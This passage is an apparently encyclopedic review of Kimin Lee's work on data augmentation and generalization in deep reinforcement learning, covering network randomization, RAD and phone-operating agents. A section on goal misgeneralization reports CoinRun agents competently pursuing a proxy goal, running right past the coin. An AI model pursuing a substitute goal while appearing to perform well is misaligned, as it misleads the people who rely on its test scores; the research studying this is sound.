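# Kimin Lee's work on generalization and data augmentation in deep reinforcement learning

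## Why trained agents fail in changed surroundings, and why that matters for safe deployment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with a neural network, and it has produced strong players of Go, chess and StarCraft. But programs trained this way often fail when their surroundings change in ways a human player would hardly notice. Kimin Lee, a machine learning researcher at KAIST, a university in South Korea, co-wrote three papers in 2019 and 2020 on this weakness and ways to reduce it. *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) trained a game-playing program on images altered by a random filter. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) trained a program on altered copies of its observations. *Context-aware Dynamics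 Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2020) used a summary of recent experience to deal with changes in physics.

### How an agent learns, and what its score measures

One example is CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels. The agent, the program that plays the game, starts at the left end of a level and has 1,000 timesteps to reach a coin at the right end, past pits and moving obstacles that kill it on contact. At each timestep it receives an observation, a 64-by-64-pixel image of the game, and chooses an action such as a step or a jump. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts that rule. In the usual version, the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else.

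Since the reward comes only at the end, the agent has to learn which early actions lead to it. The quantity it learns to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at timestep t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The CoinRun experiments described here use a γ of 0.999, so a coin 200 steps away adds about 8.2 to the return and a coin 20 steps away adds about 9.8. A policy that takes longer to reach the coin or falls into a pit therefore has a lower expected return.

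Lee and colleagues trained an agent on one CoinRun level for 100 million timesteps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent collected the coin every time on that level, but in only 34.6% of attempts when they changed just the style of the background. This drop of about 65 percentage points is the generalization gap, the difference between an agent's performance in its training environments and in unseen ones. The test was zero-shot, meaning that the agent got no further training on the new backgrounds. It needed to make the same jumps as before, but its training had not required the network to distinguish the pits and the coin from the scenery behind them.

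Some changes affect how an environment behaves, not just how it looks, as a new background does, and these call for a different remedy. In CartPole, a simple control task, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole from falling over. If the pole becomes heavier, the same push in the same position has a different result. This is a change in the environment's dynamics, the rule that determines the next state from the present state and the action. In their paper on context-aware models, Lee and colleagues report that even a minimal change in the pole's mass spoils an ordinary learned model's predictions and the plans based on them. Similarly, a robot with a damaged joint may see its surroundings accurately and still misjudge what its own movements will do.

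Domain randomization is an established remedy for both kinds of change. It trains an agent in many versions of a simulator whose rendering or physics varies at random, in the hope that the real world will look like another version. Lee and colleagues say they sought a simpler method because domain randomization needs a simulator that the developer can alter. Data augmentation, which means training on copies of the data altered in ways that should preserve their meaning, needs only the images that the environment produces. Because it changes only images, it can recolour a wall but can't make a pole heavier, so changed dynamics needed a separate method.

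### Lee's path to the problem

Lee worked on network randomization while at the University of Michigan. According to KAIST, Lee completed a doctorate at KAIST in 2020, joined the roboticist Pieter Abbeel at the University of California, Berkeley, as a postdoctoral fellow, moved to Google Research and then returned to KAIST as an assistant professor. Lee's interest in unfamiliar conditions began before the three papers. The *Kimin Lee* page of the bibliography dblp lists two papers from 2018 on getting classifiers to detect inputs unlike their training data. Lee also co-wrote *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), which reports that training language models to carry out tasks as agents can unintentionally make them less safe, and proposes inserting a prefix to steer their responses.

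### From a test score to deployment

Developers use tests to decide whether a system is fit for release, but those tests are less reliable guides when the conditions of use differ from those of training, a problem known as distribution shift. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) list it as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. They argue that most learned systems are assured of performing well only if training and test conditions are identical. That condition is hard to check and rare in practice. The CoinRun agent's perfect score correctly measured its performance on only one background.

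Poor performance in new conditions is more dangerous when the system gives no warning. A policy outputs an action for any image, and the action doesn't show whether training covered the case. Amodei and colleagues had seen a similar problem in speech recognition, where systems trained on clean recordings did badly on noisy ones but remained highly confident in their wrong transcriptions. A medical classifier that is confidently wrong may never prompt a doctor to look. Automatic safety checks don't necessarily help, because many are learned systems too. If a robot uses its own vision system to check whether a route is clear, that check can also fail without warning when the surroundings are strange enough.

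An agent's mistakes also affect the situations it faces next, unlike a classifier's error on a single photograph. An agent that misjudges a jump may land in a position it never met in training and have to choose its next action from there, so one error can take it further from the conditions it knows. Outside a game, the intermediate steps may also do damage. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that uses harsh factory products in an office or tries to wash a pet, and an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently perceives a shortage in one region.

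*Concrete Problems* asks that a system in new conditions often perform well and that it detect when it is performing badly. Lee's three papers on reinforcement learning address the first demand, and the 2018 work on unfamiliar inputs addresses part of the second, for classifiers. The two demands are complementary, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. *Concrete Problems* describes training under many different conditions, an approach that includes domain randomization, as promising, but warns that developers should stress-test the result on conditions substantially different from any in training. It adds that even then, a system probably still needs a way to tell when an input is too novel. A later survey, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), pairs specific causes of shift with specific safety problems and argues that methods from one field can often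 be used in the other.

The three papers briefly connect this problem to deployment. In *Network Randomization*, Lee and colleagues write that poor generalization makes agents unreliable in applications such as health care and finance. The paper on context-aware models calls methods that ignore changed dynamics "unreliable for real-life deployment". These remarks explain why the problem is worth studying, but all the reinforcement learning experiments took place in games and simulated control tasks, so they provide no findings about hospitals or markets.

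Laskin and colleagues go further in a statement on broader impact. They hope for robots that help with elderly care and disinfection, but concede that deep reinforcement learning was still far from practical for robotics problems of real-world complexity. They warn that an agent will optimise whatever reward someone specifies, so with a bad reward "the more powerful the RL, the worse the outcome". They therefore call for safety research alongside better algorithms, and cite *Concrete Problems*. All of these are joint statements by the papers' authors and do not show Lee's own views.

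Bad rewards are a real risk, but an agent may not optimise the specified reward even when that reward is exactly right.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divided failures under distribution shift into two kinds. In the familiar kind, the agent loses its skill and gets stuck, falls into pits or moves about uselessly. In goal misgeneralization, the agent still acts competently but pursues something other than the intended goal. "Goal" here means the reward that the agent's behaviour appears to optimise, and does not imply an inner wish.

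The distinction can be made precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path through an environment. Either something pursuing one of a set of possible goals produced the path, or a fixed rule with no goal did. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low and the goal-directed explanation is, on average, more probable. Langosco and colleagues tested this on paths they had constructed in a small grid world. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed, compared with 0.0674 for a path that imitated lost skill. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, so they relied on experiments for CoinRun.

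The PPO agents trained for 200 million timesteps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. When the coin was moved to random reachable places, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin during training, and the agents had learned to go right.

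To test whether the agent was heading for the right-hand side or the wall, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected return from each situation. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. The same training run had thus produced an agent that headed right and a critic that valued being near the wall, when the intended goal for both was the coin.

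The score alone hides much of this failure, because an agent heading right will often run into the coin by accident. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, used to measure how often an agent picks up the coin in passing, did so in 55.50%. The study suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come only from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

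Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that more variation reduced it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent could then find coins anywhere. Neither figure can be assumed to apply to other tasks. In a maze where a mouse had to find cheese, Langosco's group varied the cheese's position within a growing region around one corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

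### How much variation is enough?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few training levels that separate the true goal from a substitute may not be enough. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and only a fraction α of levels separate the two goals, a policy that pursues the substitute everywhere loses at most α in average return. In practice, training stops short of the best possible policy, so it can produce this one if the acceptable shortfall is α or more. In their three grid-world games, domain randomization kept producing agents that pursued the substitute until the separating levels made up about 1% of training in one game and about 10% in the other two.

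Their alternative is to train on the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. A mouse that always heads for the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so training for high regret will find those levels and repeat them. In the ideal case, the agent provably does nearly as well as possible under any shift within the specified set of levels. In practice, the approach worked better than domain randomization in most settings, including the cheese-in-the-corner game with only 1% separating levels. However, the strongest version used an exact solver to compute the best return. When regret was estimated from experience, one method did worse than domain randomization in the most complex game. The approach also assumes that training can reach the separating levels and that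 the reward is correct on them.

Without any such levels, reward gives no basis for choosing between goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows formally that if two goals recommend the same best policies throughout training but diverge substantially elsewhere, a training process that may return any capable agent with optimal training behaviour may return one that pursues the wrong goal. This result shows only what can happen; what agents learn in practice depends on their networks and their history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, in one or two stages, and then offered them 276 pairings of objects. Simple preference scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs, although training had done nothing to make choices between such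 pairs consistent. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. A designer can't safely guess in advance which goal an agent will learn in place of the intended one. Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour, whereas an agent that Langosco's group trained to find a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time.

The coin experiment has since become a standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain how an AI system can become misaligned. It also shows a limit of the methods that Lee and colleagues developed. Recolouring a CoinRun level doesn't move the coin from the right-hand end. An agent trained on recoloured levels learns to jump pits against any background, which fixes the loss of skill, but "go right" and "get the coin" still earn the same reward. Training on 100,000 different levels didn't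 help Langosco's agents, because the coin was at the right-hand end in all of them. A filter that makes the coin's colour unreliable could even leave its position as the more reliable cue, though this is conjecture. The coin is also at the far right in the CoinRun tests of *Network Randomization*, so the success rate can't distinguish an agent that seeks coins from one that runs to the end.

Greater robustness may even make failures more harmful. An agent that loses its skill in new surroundings can do harm only through incompetence, but Langosco and colleagues argue that one that keeps its skill can use it to reach arbitrarily bad states in pursuit of the wrong goal. In CoinRun the agent only misses a coin, and the experiment doesn't measure how much harm such a failure would do elsewhere.

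## Network randomization: training behind a random image filter

To stop an agent from depending on one background, Lee and colleagues changed the look of the images throughout training by passing them through a filter with randomly drawn weights. This filter, now usually called a random convolution, alters colours and textures but largely preserves shapes and layout. The agent has to rely on the features that remain, such as the outline of a pit, to earn its reward reliably.

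### How the method works

The filter is a single convolutional layer with a kernel size of 3, so it computes each new pixel from a 3-by-3 block of old ones. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so a block contains 27 values. Each of the new pixel's three colour values is a weighted sum of those 27, which gives the filter 81 weights. The same weights apply everywhere in the image, and the output is the same size as the input.

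Here is an invented illustration. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the filter uses only the pixel itself and not its eight neighbours. Five pixels in a row show sky, sky, coin, coin, sky. The sky is pure blue (0, 0, 1) and the coin is pure yellow (1, 1, 0). The random weights happen to be these:

new red = 0.2 × red − 0.1 × green + 0.8 × blue

new green = 0.5 × red + 0.2 × green + 0.3 × blue

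new blue = −0.3 × red + 0.9 × green + 0.1 × blue

Every sky pixel becomes (0.8, 0.3, 0.1), an orange, and every coin pixel becomes (0.1, 0.7, 0.6), a blue-green. The colours change, but the two coin pixels still match and the coin still starts at the third pixel. With a 3-by-3 filter, the output at the coin's edge would also mix in some sky colour, so two pixels of the same colour would still match only if their surrounding pixels matched too.

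Training runs in rounds. In each round, the program leaves the images unchanged with probability 0.1. Otherwise it draws a new filter, taking every weight from a normal distribution centred on zero and scaled so that the filtered image keeps roughly the variance of the original. The agent then plays for 256 timesteps in each of 32 copies of the game, with the filter fixed, and PPO updates the policy from this experience. 100 million timesteps therefore take about 12,000 rounds. Lee and colleagues kept some clean images because training only on altered ones can make learning harder. Of the fractions of clean images they tried on a large set of CoinRun levels, 0.1 gave the best results on unseen levels.

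In simplified form, training minimises this policy loss:

L_policy = average of [ −log π(aₜ | f(sₜ; φ); θ) × Rₜ ]

Here sₜ is the image at timestep t, f is the filter with random weights φ, and π is the policy with learned weights θ. The policy gives a probability to the action aₜ the agent took, and Rₜ is the return that followed. Lowering the loss makes actions with high returns more probable. (PPO uses a more elaborate version, based on how much better an action turned out than expected.) Training adjusts θ but not φ, and the only change from ordinary training is that the policy receives f(sₜ; φ) instead of sₜ.

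A second term, the feature-matching loss, compares the network's internal responses to the filtered and the clean image. Let h stand for the hidden features, the numbers that the policy network computes in its last layer but one:

L_FM = average of ‖h(f(sₜ; φ); θ) − h(sₜ; θ)‖²

L = L_policy + 0.002 × L_FM

The feature-matching loss is the squared distance between the two sets of features. Reducing it makes the network respond to a recoloured pit much as it does to the original.

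The filters stay in place after training. For each image the program draws ten of them, computes the action probabilities behind each one and takes the average:

π(a | s; θ) ≈ (1/10) × [ π(a | f(s; φ₁); θ) + … + π(a | f(s; φ₁₀); θ) ]

Averaging across filters makes it less likely that a single bad filter will make the agent miss a jump. Success rates rose and became steadier as the number of filters increased, but levelled off at around ten filters. Using ten filters requires ten passes through the network for every action.

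### What the experiments found

The first experiment used the single CoinRun level on which plain PPO's success rate had dropped from 100% to 34.6%. Lee and colleagues trained on one blue desert background, tested on 26 others and averaged the results over three training runs. Cutout, which covers parts of the image with randomly coloured boxes, raised success on the unseen backgrounds to 41.9%. Colour jitter, which varies brightness, contrast and saturation, raised it to 43.1%, and network randomization raised it to 78.1%. Dropout, a penalty on large weights, and batch normalization, which are standard ways to discourage a network from memorising its training data, did no better than plain PPO.

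Colour jitter probably helped less because its changes are milder. It scales brightness, contrast and saturation by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, so a blue sky stays roughly blue, whereas a random filter can turn it orange. The filter accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Agents trained without the feature-matching loss reached 76.7%, and adding the loss raised this by only 1.4 points, which is well within the variation between runs.

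The researchers also examined the agent's hidden features, because a higher score doesn't show that the agent has learned to ignore the background. They recorded people playing the level against the familiar background and two unfamiliar ones, and passed the recordings through the trained networks. For each frame of the familiar recording, they found the frame of an unfamiliar recording with the closest hidden features, then found the closest match to that frame in the familiar recording. If the network represents a situation the same way regardless of background, this process should return to the original frame. It returned to within one frame of the original for 18.9% of frames with plain PPO and 67.8% with network randomization. In a stricter test that went through both unfamiliar recordings, the figures were 4.4% and 43.3%. Network randomization had made the hidden features much less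 dependent on the background, but they still depended on it considerably.

They also used Grad-CAM, which marks the regions of an image that most influence a network's output, and used entropy to measure how widely those regions were spread. On unfamiliar backgrounds, the entropy rose from 2.77 to 3.54 for plain PPO, but only from 2.28 to 2.44 for the agent trained behind filters. That agent's decisions still depended on a few places in the image, such as obstacles and coins.

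The larger CoinRun experiment was harder. Agents trained on 500 levels that used half of the game's visual themes, then were tested on 1,000 other levels with unseen backgrounds, floors, characters and obstacles. Agents trained with network randomization collected the coin in 58.7% of attempts on the test levels, compared with 39.8% for cutout. In their training environments they succeeded 99.6% of the time, so the generalization gap was still about 41 percentage points. The test levels also differed in layout, and recolouring images does not prepare an agent for new layouts.

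Lee and colleagues used the same large set of levels to test where to put the random layer, this time without the feature-matching loss. The deeper in the network they put it, the worse the agents did on unseen levels. Random layers on the network's shortcut connections, which carry a signal past some of its layers, helped, but no more than one at the input. A likely reason is that early layers respond mainly to colour and texture, while later ones combine these into objects. Randomness at the input changes details the agent should ignore, but deeper in the network it can disrupt the information the agent needs to recognize objects.

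The researchers also compared network randomization with domain randomization on two further tasks. In DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D game, the agent had 90 seconds to find as many goal objects as it could in a maze, at ten points each. The test changed the style of the walls and floors. In the second task, a simulated robot arm had to lift a block from a table, and the test used five unseen combinations of table, floor and block styles. For domain randomization, the researchers trained plain PPO in 16 versions of the maze or 25 versions of the robot's surroundings. The results table gives mean scores in unseen environments, with standard deviations over three runs.

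| Training method | Maze | Block lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO, one environment | 55.4 ± 33.2 | 59.2 ± 31.9 |
| Plain PPO, 16 or 25 environments | 218.3 ± 99.2 | 168.8 ± 155.8 |
| Network randomization, one environment | 358.2 ± 81.5 | 356.8 ± 15.4 |

Training in one environment with random filters therefore gave better results than training in 16 or 25 environments without them. But those environments were a small form of domain randomization. The 25 robot environments combined five table colours with five block colours, whereas a simulator can generate new colours, textures and lighting for every episode. The experiment did not compare filters with that kind of continual variation. The block-lifting result for domain randomization is also very uncertain, since its standard deviation is nearly as large as its mean.

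The filters also gave some protection against deliberate interference. The researchers shifted every pixel value very slightly in the direction that made the agent's preferred action less probable. On the single CoinRun level, this cut plain PPO's success rate from 100% to 61.5%, while the agent trained behind filters fell only to 88.0%. In the maze, both agents lost about half their score, so the filters gave almost no protection.

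### When colour carries the meaning

An experiment outside reinforcement learning shows most directly what the filter removes. Lee and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs of bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. An ordinary network got 40.3% right, worse than guessing, because it relied heavily on brightness. Turning the images grey raised accuracy to 70.9%, and random filters raised it to 84.4%. The filters work here because their weights are as likely to be negative as positive. A dark animal often comes out bright, so brightness stops predicting the label and the network has to use other features, such as shape. An earlier method had reached 90.3%, but it required knowing what the bias was and started from a network pretrained on a large image collection.

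Brightness was a misleading cue in that test, but when colour matters, the same filter removes information the agent needs. The researchers acknowledge that their method would fail in an extreme case where good and bad objects have the same shape and differ only in colour. They then tried a version of CoinRun in which the agent had to collect a gold coin and avoid a silver one, and the agent did well, even on unseen backgrounds. But the layout was the same in training and testing, so the agent could have learned where the good coin was without telling gold from silver, an explanation the researchers themselves suggest. Swapping the two coins at test time would have been more informative.

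They also argue that the method can handle puzzles in which a coloured key opens a door of the same colour. This is plausible because, as in the pixel example, the key and door pass through the same filter and so still match afterwards, but they report no experiment on it. Alternatively, they suggest using a larger share of clean images when colour matters, which would presumably give up some of the method's benefit.

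Agarwal, Machado and colleagues later ran a more direct test in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their agent moved towards an obstacle and had to jump at exactly the right distance. In the basic version, colour did not matter, and random convolution solved 50.7% of unseen tasks, compared with 17.8% for standard regularisation. In a second version, the agent had to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. Random convolution solved only 6.2% of the unseen red tasks, compared with 19.5% for standard regularisation. Each image contained a single obstacle, so the agent could not compare its colour with that of a matching key or door. These results are averages over 100 runs and are much more reliable than those of the coin test, although the agents learned by imitating correct play and not from rewards.

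Users of the method therefore need to know in advance that colour is irrelevant to the task. For example, a robot trained behind random filters might learn to ignore whether a warning lamp is red or green, and a test that changed only the wallpaper would not reveal this problem.

The method also deals only with changes in appearance, and it handles some better than others. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020) reports that random convolution prepared agents well for new colours but less well for moving video backgrounds. Every reinforcement learning result above comes from three training runs, which are enough to establish a rise as large as the one on the single CoinRun level but not to rank methods a few points apart. Researchers still use random convolution, often alongside other alterations. In *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement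 Learning Generalization* (2026), each training batch is equally likely to get random convolution or a blend with an unrelated photograph.

### Varied surroundings for agents that operate phones

Lee's group later also varied the surroundings of agents that carry out tasks on a phone. *B-MoCA* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2024) includes 131 everyday Android tasks, such as creating an alarm or turning on airplane mode, and 45 phone configurations, 35 for training and 10 for testing. The configurations differ in icon position and size, wallpaper, language and device type.

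Several of the agents were large language models that read a text description of the screen and output the next tap or swipe. They had no training on the benchmark. The table shows the percentage of the 131 tasks they completed in three of the test configurations.

| Configuration | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with all needed apps on the home screen | 55.73 | 39.69 | 36.90 |
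| Icons rearranged and resized | 48.85 | 31.30 | 19.34 |
| Wallpaper and language changed as well | 42.75 | 25.45 | 16.79 |

GPT-4o lost 13 percentage points between the first and last configurations, and Llama 3 lost more than half of its successes. These agents received only text, so unfamiliar colours can't explain the drop. When Lee and colleagues changed one feature at a time for GPT-4o, moving the icons hurt performance most, while changing the language had fairly little effect. For instance, if the Wikipedia icon was missing from the home screen, the agent sometimes tapped the Walmart icon instead of looking further. Part of the drop occurred because the task became harder: an agent that has to search for an app needs more steps, and each task has a step limit.

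Agents trained on the benchmark had a generalization gap much like the one in CoinRun. One type learned from screen images by imitating human demonstrations. On the task of opening the "add a language" page, it succeeded more than 90% of the time in its training configurations and less than 60% in the test ones. More variety seemed to help, as success in unseen configurations was 23% after training on 7 configurations and 53% after training on 35. However, the larger set also contained 210 demonstrations instead of 42, so the extra data may explain some or all of the gain. Another agent, trained by reinforcement learning to call 911, earned the maximum reward in its single training configuration but failed in a slightly different one.

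Models have since become much better at the tasks. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions*, tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on 119 of the B-MoCA tasks. It completed 78.71% of them by operating the screen. When it could also call small programs that AI had written and tested beforehand to read or change an app's data directly, it completed 82.35%. These runs didn't include the rearranged home screens, so we can't tell from them whether the loss from a changed layout has shrunk.

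Evidence from another group suggests that the problem remains, at least for open-source agents. In *AndroidReality*, Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them while altering the display, interrupting tasks with pop-ups, or delaying and dropping the agents' taps. Overall success fell by 13 to 36 percentage points, and larger models were not reliably more robust. Changes to the display, such as a new font size, theme or screen orientation, caused the largest and most consistent losses. Agents often tapped where a button would have been in the usual layout and, when nothing happened, tapped there again, in extreme cases dozens of times.

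Liu and colleagues reduced such failures without retraining. Before each action, a second call to the same model checks whether the agent is stuck, whether its last action had the intended effect, and whether it is still working on the task. If the check finds a problem, the model tries a different action. For one agent, this cut failed tasks from 60 to 50 out of 116 under altered conditions, and from 44 to 35 under normal ones.

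## Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data: altering observations, keeping the algorithm

Network randomization altered images only with a random filter, and it added a loss term to the training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, Michael Laskin and Lee, who contributed equally, and their colleagues tested how much an agent gains from altered images alone. Their method, RAD, leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, and they compared ten kinds of alteration.

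The paper claims that RAD lets an agent learn a task from less experience, and also that it helps the agent in environments it has never seen. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

### How the method works

RAD works with both SAC and PPO. SAC is a standard algorithm for tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot's joints. It stores the observation, action, reward and next observation from every step. To learn, it repeatedly draws a random batch of these records, 512 at a time in the main experiments. RAD randomly alters the images in the batch before SAC uses them. If SAC draws the same record again, RAD alters its images differently, so one step of experience provides many different training examples. PPO learns only from recent experience, so RAD alters the images from that experience.

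A single image doesn't show movement, so each observation in the SAC experiments consists of three consecutive frames. RAD alters all three in the same way. Suppose a ball is 40, 42 and 44 pixels from the left edge in the three frames. Shifting every frame by 5 pixels gives 45, 47 and 49, and the ball still moves 2 pixels per frame. Shifting the frames separately by 0, 5 and 1 would give 40, 47 and 45, so the ball would seem to reverse direction.

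Translate and crop had the largest effect on learning speed. Translate places the whole image at a random position inside a larger black frame. A 100-by-100-pixel image in a 108-by-108 frame can sit 0 to 8 pixels from the left edge and 0 to 8 from the top, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 positions. Crop cuts a smaller patch out of the image at a random position. An 84-by-84 patch of a 100-by-100 image has 17 × 17 = 289 possible positions, and each one leaves out part of the image's border.

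The other eight alterations are:

- window, which blacks out everything outside a random rectangle without moving the rest;
- grayscale, which removes the colour from some images;
- cutout, which covers a small patch in black;
- cutout-colour, which covers the patch in a random colour;
- flip, which mirrors the image left to right;
- rotate, which turns it by a multiple of 90 degrees;
- colour jitter, which varies hue, saturation and brightness;
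- random convolution, the filter from network randomization.

Some augmentations can change the meaning of the data. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) point out in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that flipping an image swaps the rewards for going left and right. The stored action stays the same, so the agent trains on misleading data.

### Faster learning in the same environment

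Laskin and colleagues measured learning speed on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of tasks that involve controlling simulated bodies. They trained and tested in the same environment, so the scores don't measure generalization. The table gives average scores over ten runs, out of a maximum of 1,000. For reference, the last column gives scores for SAC with access to the body's exact positions and velocities.

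| Task | Simulator steps | SAC from images | RAD from images | SAC from exact state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 100,000 | 127 | 504 | 891 |
| Walker, walk | 500,000 | 42 | 918 | 948 |
| Cheetah, run | 100,000 | 130 | 447 | 616 |
| Cheetah, run | 500,000 | 197 | 728 | 795 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 100,000 | 200 | 828 | 835 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 500,000 | 419 | 863 | 848 |

RAD also had a higher average score than every earlier image-based method in the comparison, on all six main tasks and at both stages. Most of those methods were more complicated, for example because they also learned to reconstruct images or predict future ones. But RAD didn't always match the agent that had the exact state, and was still far behind it after 100,000 steps on Walker.

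Altered images help even when the test contains nothing new. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) offer an explanation in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*. They trained SAC with image networks of 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters, and the larger networks generally did worse, which suggests that they were memorising the limited experience. When the researchers shifted the images by up to four pixels, networks of all sizes did about equally well.

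Crop both moves the picture and hides its edges, so Laskin and colleagues tested the two effects separately to find out why it works. Translate, which only moves the picture, produced most of the gain, while window, which only hides the edges, had little effect. On Cartpole and Cheetah, translating the image within a frame just two pixels wider and taller, which allows nine positions, was enough for a clear improvement over plain SAC.

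Kostrikov and colleagues developed DrQ independently at the same time. Like RAD, it shifts images, but it also averages the critic's estimates over two shifted copies to make them less noisy. Without the averaging, DrQ is RAD with slightly different settings. After 100,000 steps, DrQ scored higher than RAD on Walker (612 to 504) but lower on Cheetah (344 to 447). These scores come from separate papers and don't establish that either method is better.

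### New levels, and the match between augmentation and shift

To test generalization, Laskin and colleagues used three games from Procgen, a suite of games with generated levels. In BigFish the agent eats smaller fish, in StarPilot it flies through a side-scrolling shooter, and in Jumper it searches a map for a carrot. PPO agents trained on 100 or 200 levels for 20 million timesteps, then played zero-shot on the full set of levels. The table shows average test scores over three runs after training on 200 levels.

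| Game | Plain PPO | Crop | Cutout-colour | Colour jitter | Random convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 4.3 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| StarPilot | 20.3 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 20.6 | 11.0 |
| Jumper | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

On BigFish, agents trained with crop on 100 levels scored 5.4, higher than plain PPO agents trained on 200. On Jumper, no augmentation beat plain PPO after training on 200 levels. Jumper's new levels have new map layouts, which were also an obstacle for agents in the large CoinRun experiment of *Network Randomization*.

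Random convolution, Lee's earlier method, did much worse than plain PPO on BigFish and StarPilot. But when Laskin and colleagues repeated the large CoinRun experiment, which tests agents on unseen visual themes, random convolution, colour jitter and cutout-colour all beat crop. The likely reason is that an augmentation helps when it resembles the change between training and testing. Training with unfamiliar colours prepares an agent for unfamiliar themes. In BigFish the fish appear in new places, which shifting the image partly imitates, while random colours may only make the fish harder to tell from the background. The paper didn't test this explanation, but later experiments support it.

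Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, compared agents trained in one fixed scene. On Walker, RAD with crop scored 400 on tests with changed colours and 606 on tests with video backgrounds, far below the 918 that Laskin's group had reported in unchanged surroundings. With the researchers' own training method, random convolution scored 760 on new colours and 612 on videos, while overlay, which blends each image with an unrelated photograph, scored 749 on colours and 819 on videos. Crop therefore speeds up learning but doesn't make the agent very robust to new scenery.

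The same pattern appears in much larger models. In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) used PPO to further train two vision-language-action models on simulated table-top tasks. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Overlay raised success under sensor noise by 27.1 percentage points for one model and 8.8 for the other. Random shifts raised success when cameras were moved by 12.0 and 19.4 points, respectively. For the second model, overlay lowered success when cameras were moved, from 39.4% to 34.0%. Each result comes from a single training run, though most of these differences are large.

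Grooten and Vanschoren recommend an augmentation that makes the kind of change the model handles worst. This is practical when developers can test the relevant changes beforehand, but it gives little guidance about unforeseen changes. Combining augmentations isn't dependable either. In Grooten and Vanschoren's experiments, overlay and shift together did worse than the better of the two alone, for both models, although *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* argues that a combination avoids a bias towards one kind of change.

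### Scaling inputs that are not images

Many agents receive numbers such as positions and velocities instead of pictures. For these, Laskin and colleagues used random amplitude scaling, which multiplies the numbers by a random factor:

s′ = s × z, with z drawn uniformly between α and β

They chose α from 0.6 and 0.8, and β from 1.2 and 1.4. If a body's position is 0.5 and its velocity is −2.0, a factor of 1.2 changes them to 0.6 and −2.4, preserving their signs and ratio. The current and next states get the same factor, just as all frames in a stack get the same shift. A second variant draws a separate factor for each number, so it preserves the signs but not the ratios.

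The paper presents this augmentation as new, but it closely resembles one in an appendix to *Network Randomization*. Lee and colleagues multiplied each input by its own random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, which is essentially the second variant. They used it for a different purpose, to help agents cope with changed dynamics. They trained a one-legged hopping robot with masses from 1 to 5 and tested it with masses from 6 to 8, and ran a similar test on CartPole. Over three runs, scaling improved performance in the unseen environments of both tasks. It probably makes a policy less dependent on exact magnitudes, though it doesn't change the physics.

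Laskin and colleagues instead measured learning speed, on six simulated tasks with four runs each. Their main table gives only the better result for each task from two variants, one with a single shared scaling factor and one with separate factors. On Cheetah, plain SAC scored 4,036, a shared factor raised this to 4,554, and separate factors lowered it to 2,787. On Walker, separate factors scored 806 and a shared factor 370. The strongest competing method there scored 597, so RAD's lead on Walker depends on switching from a shared factor to separate ones. The runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 707 for the Walker score of 806. Random amplitude scaling looks promising, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for shifting images.

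### Does altering the inputs break the algorithm?

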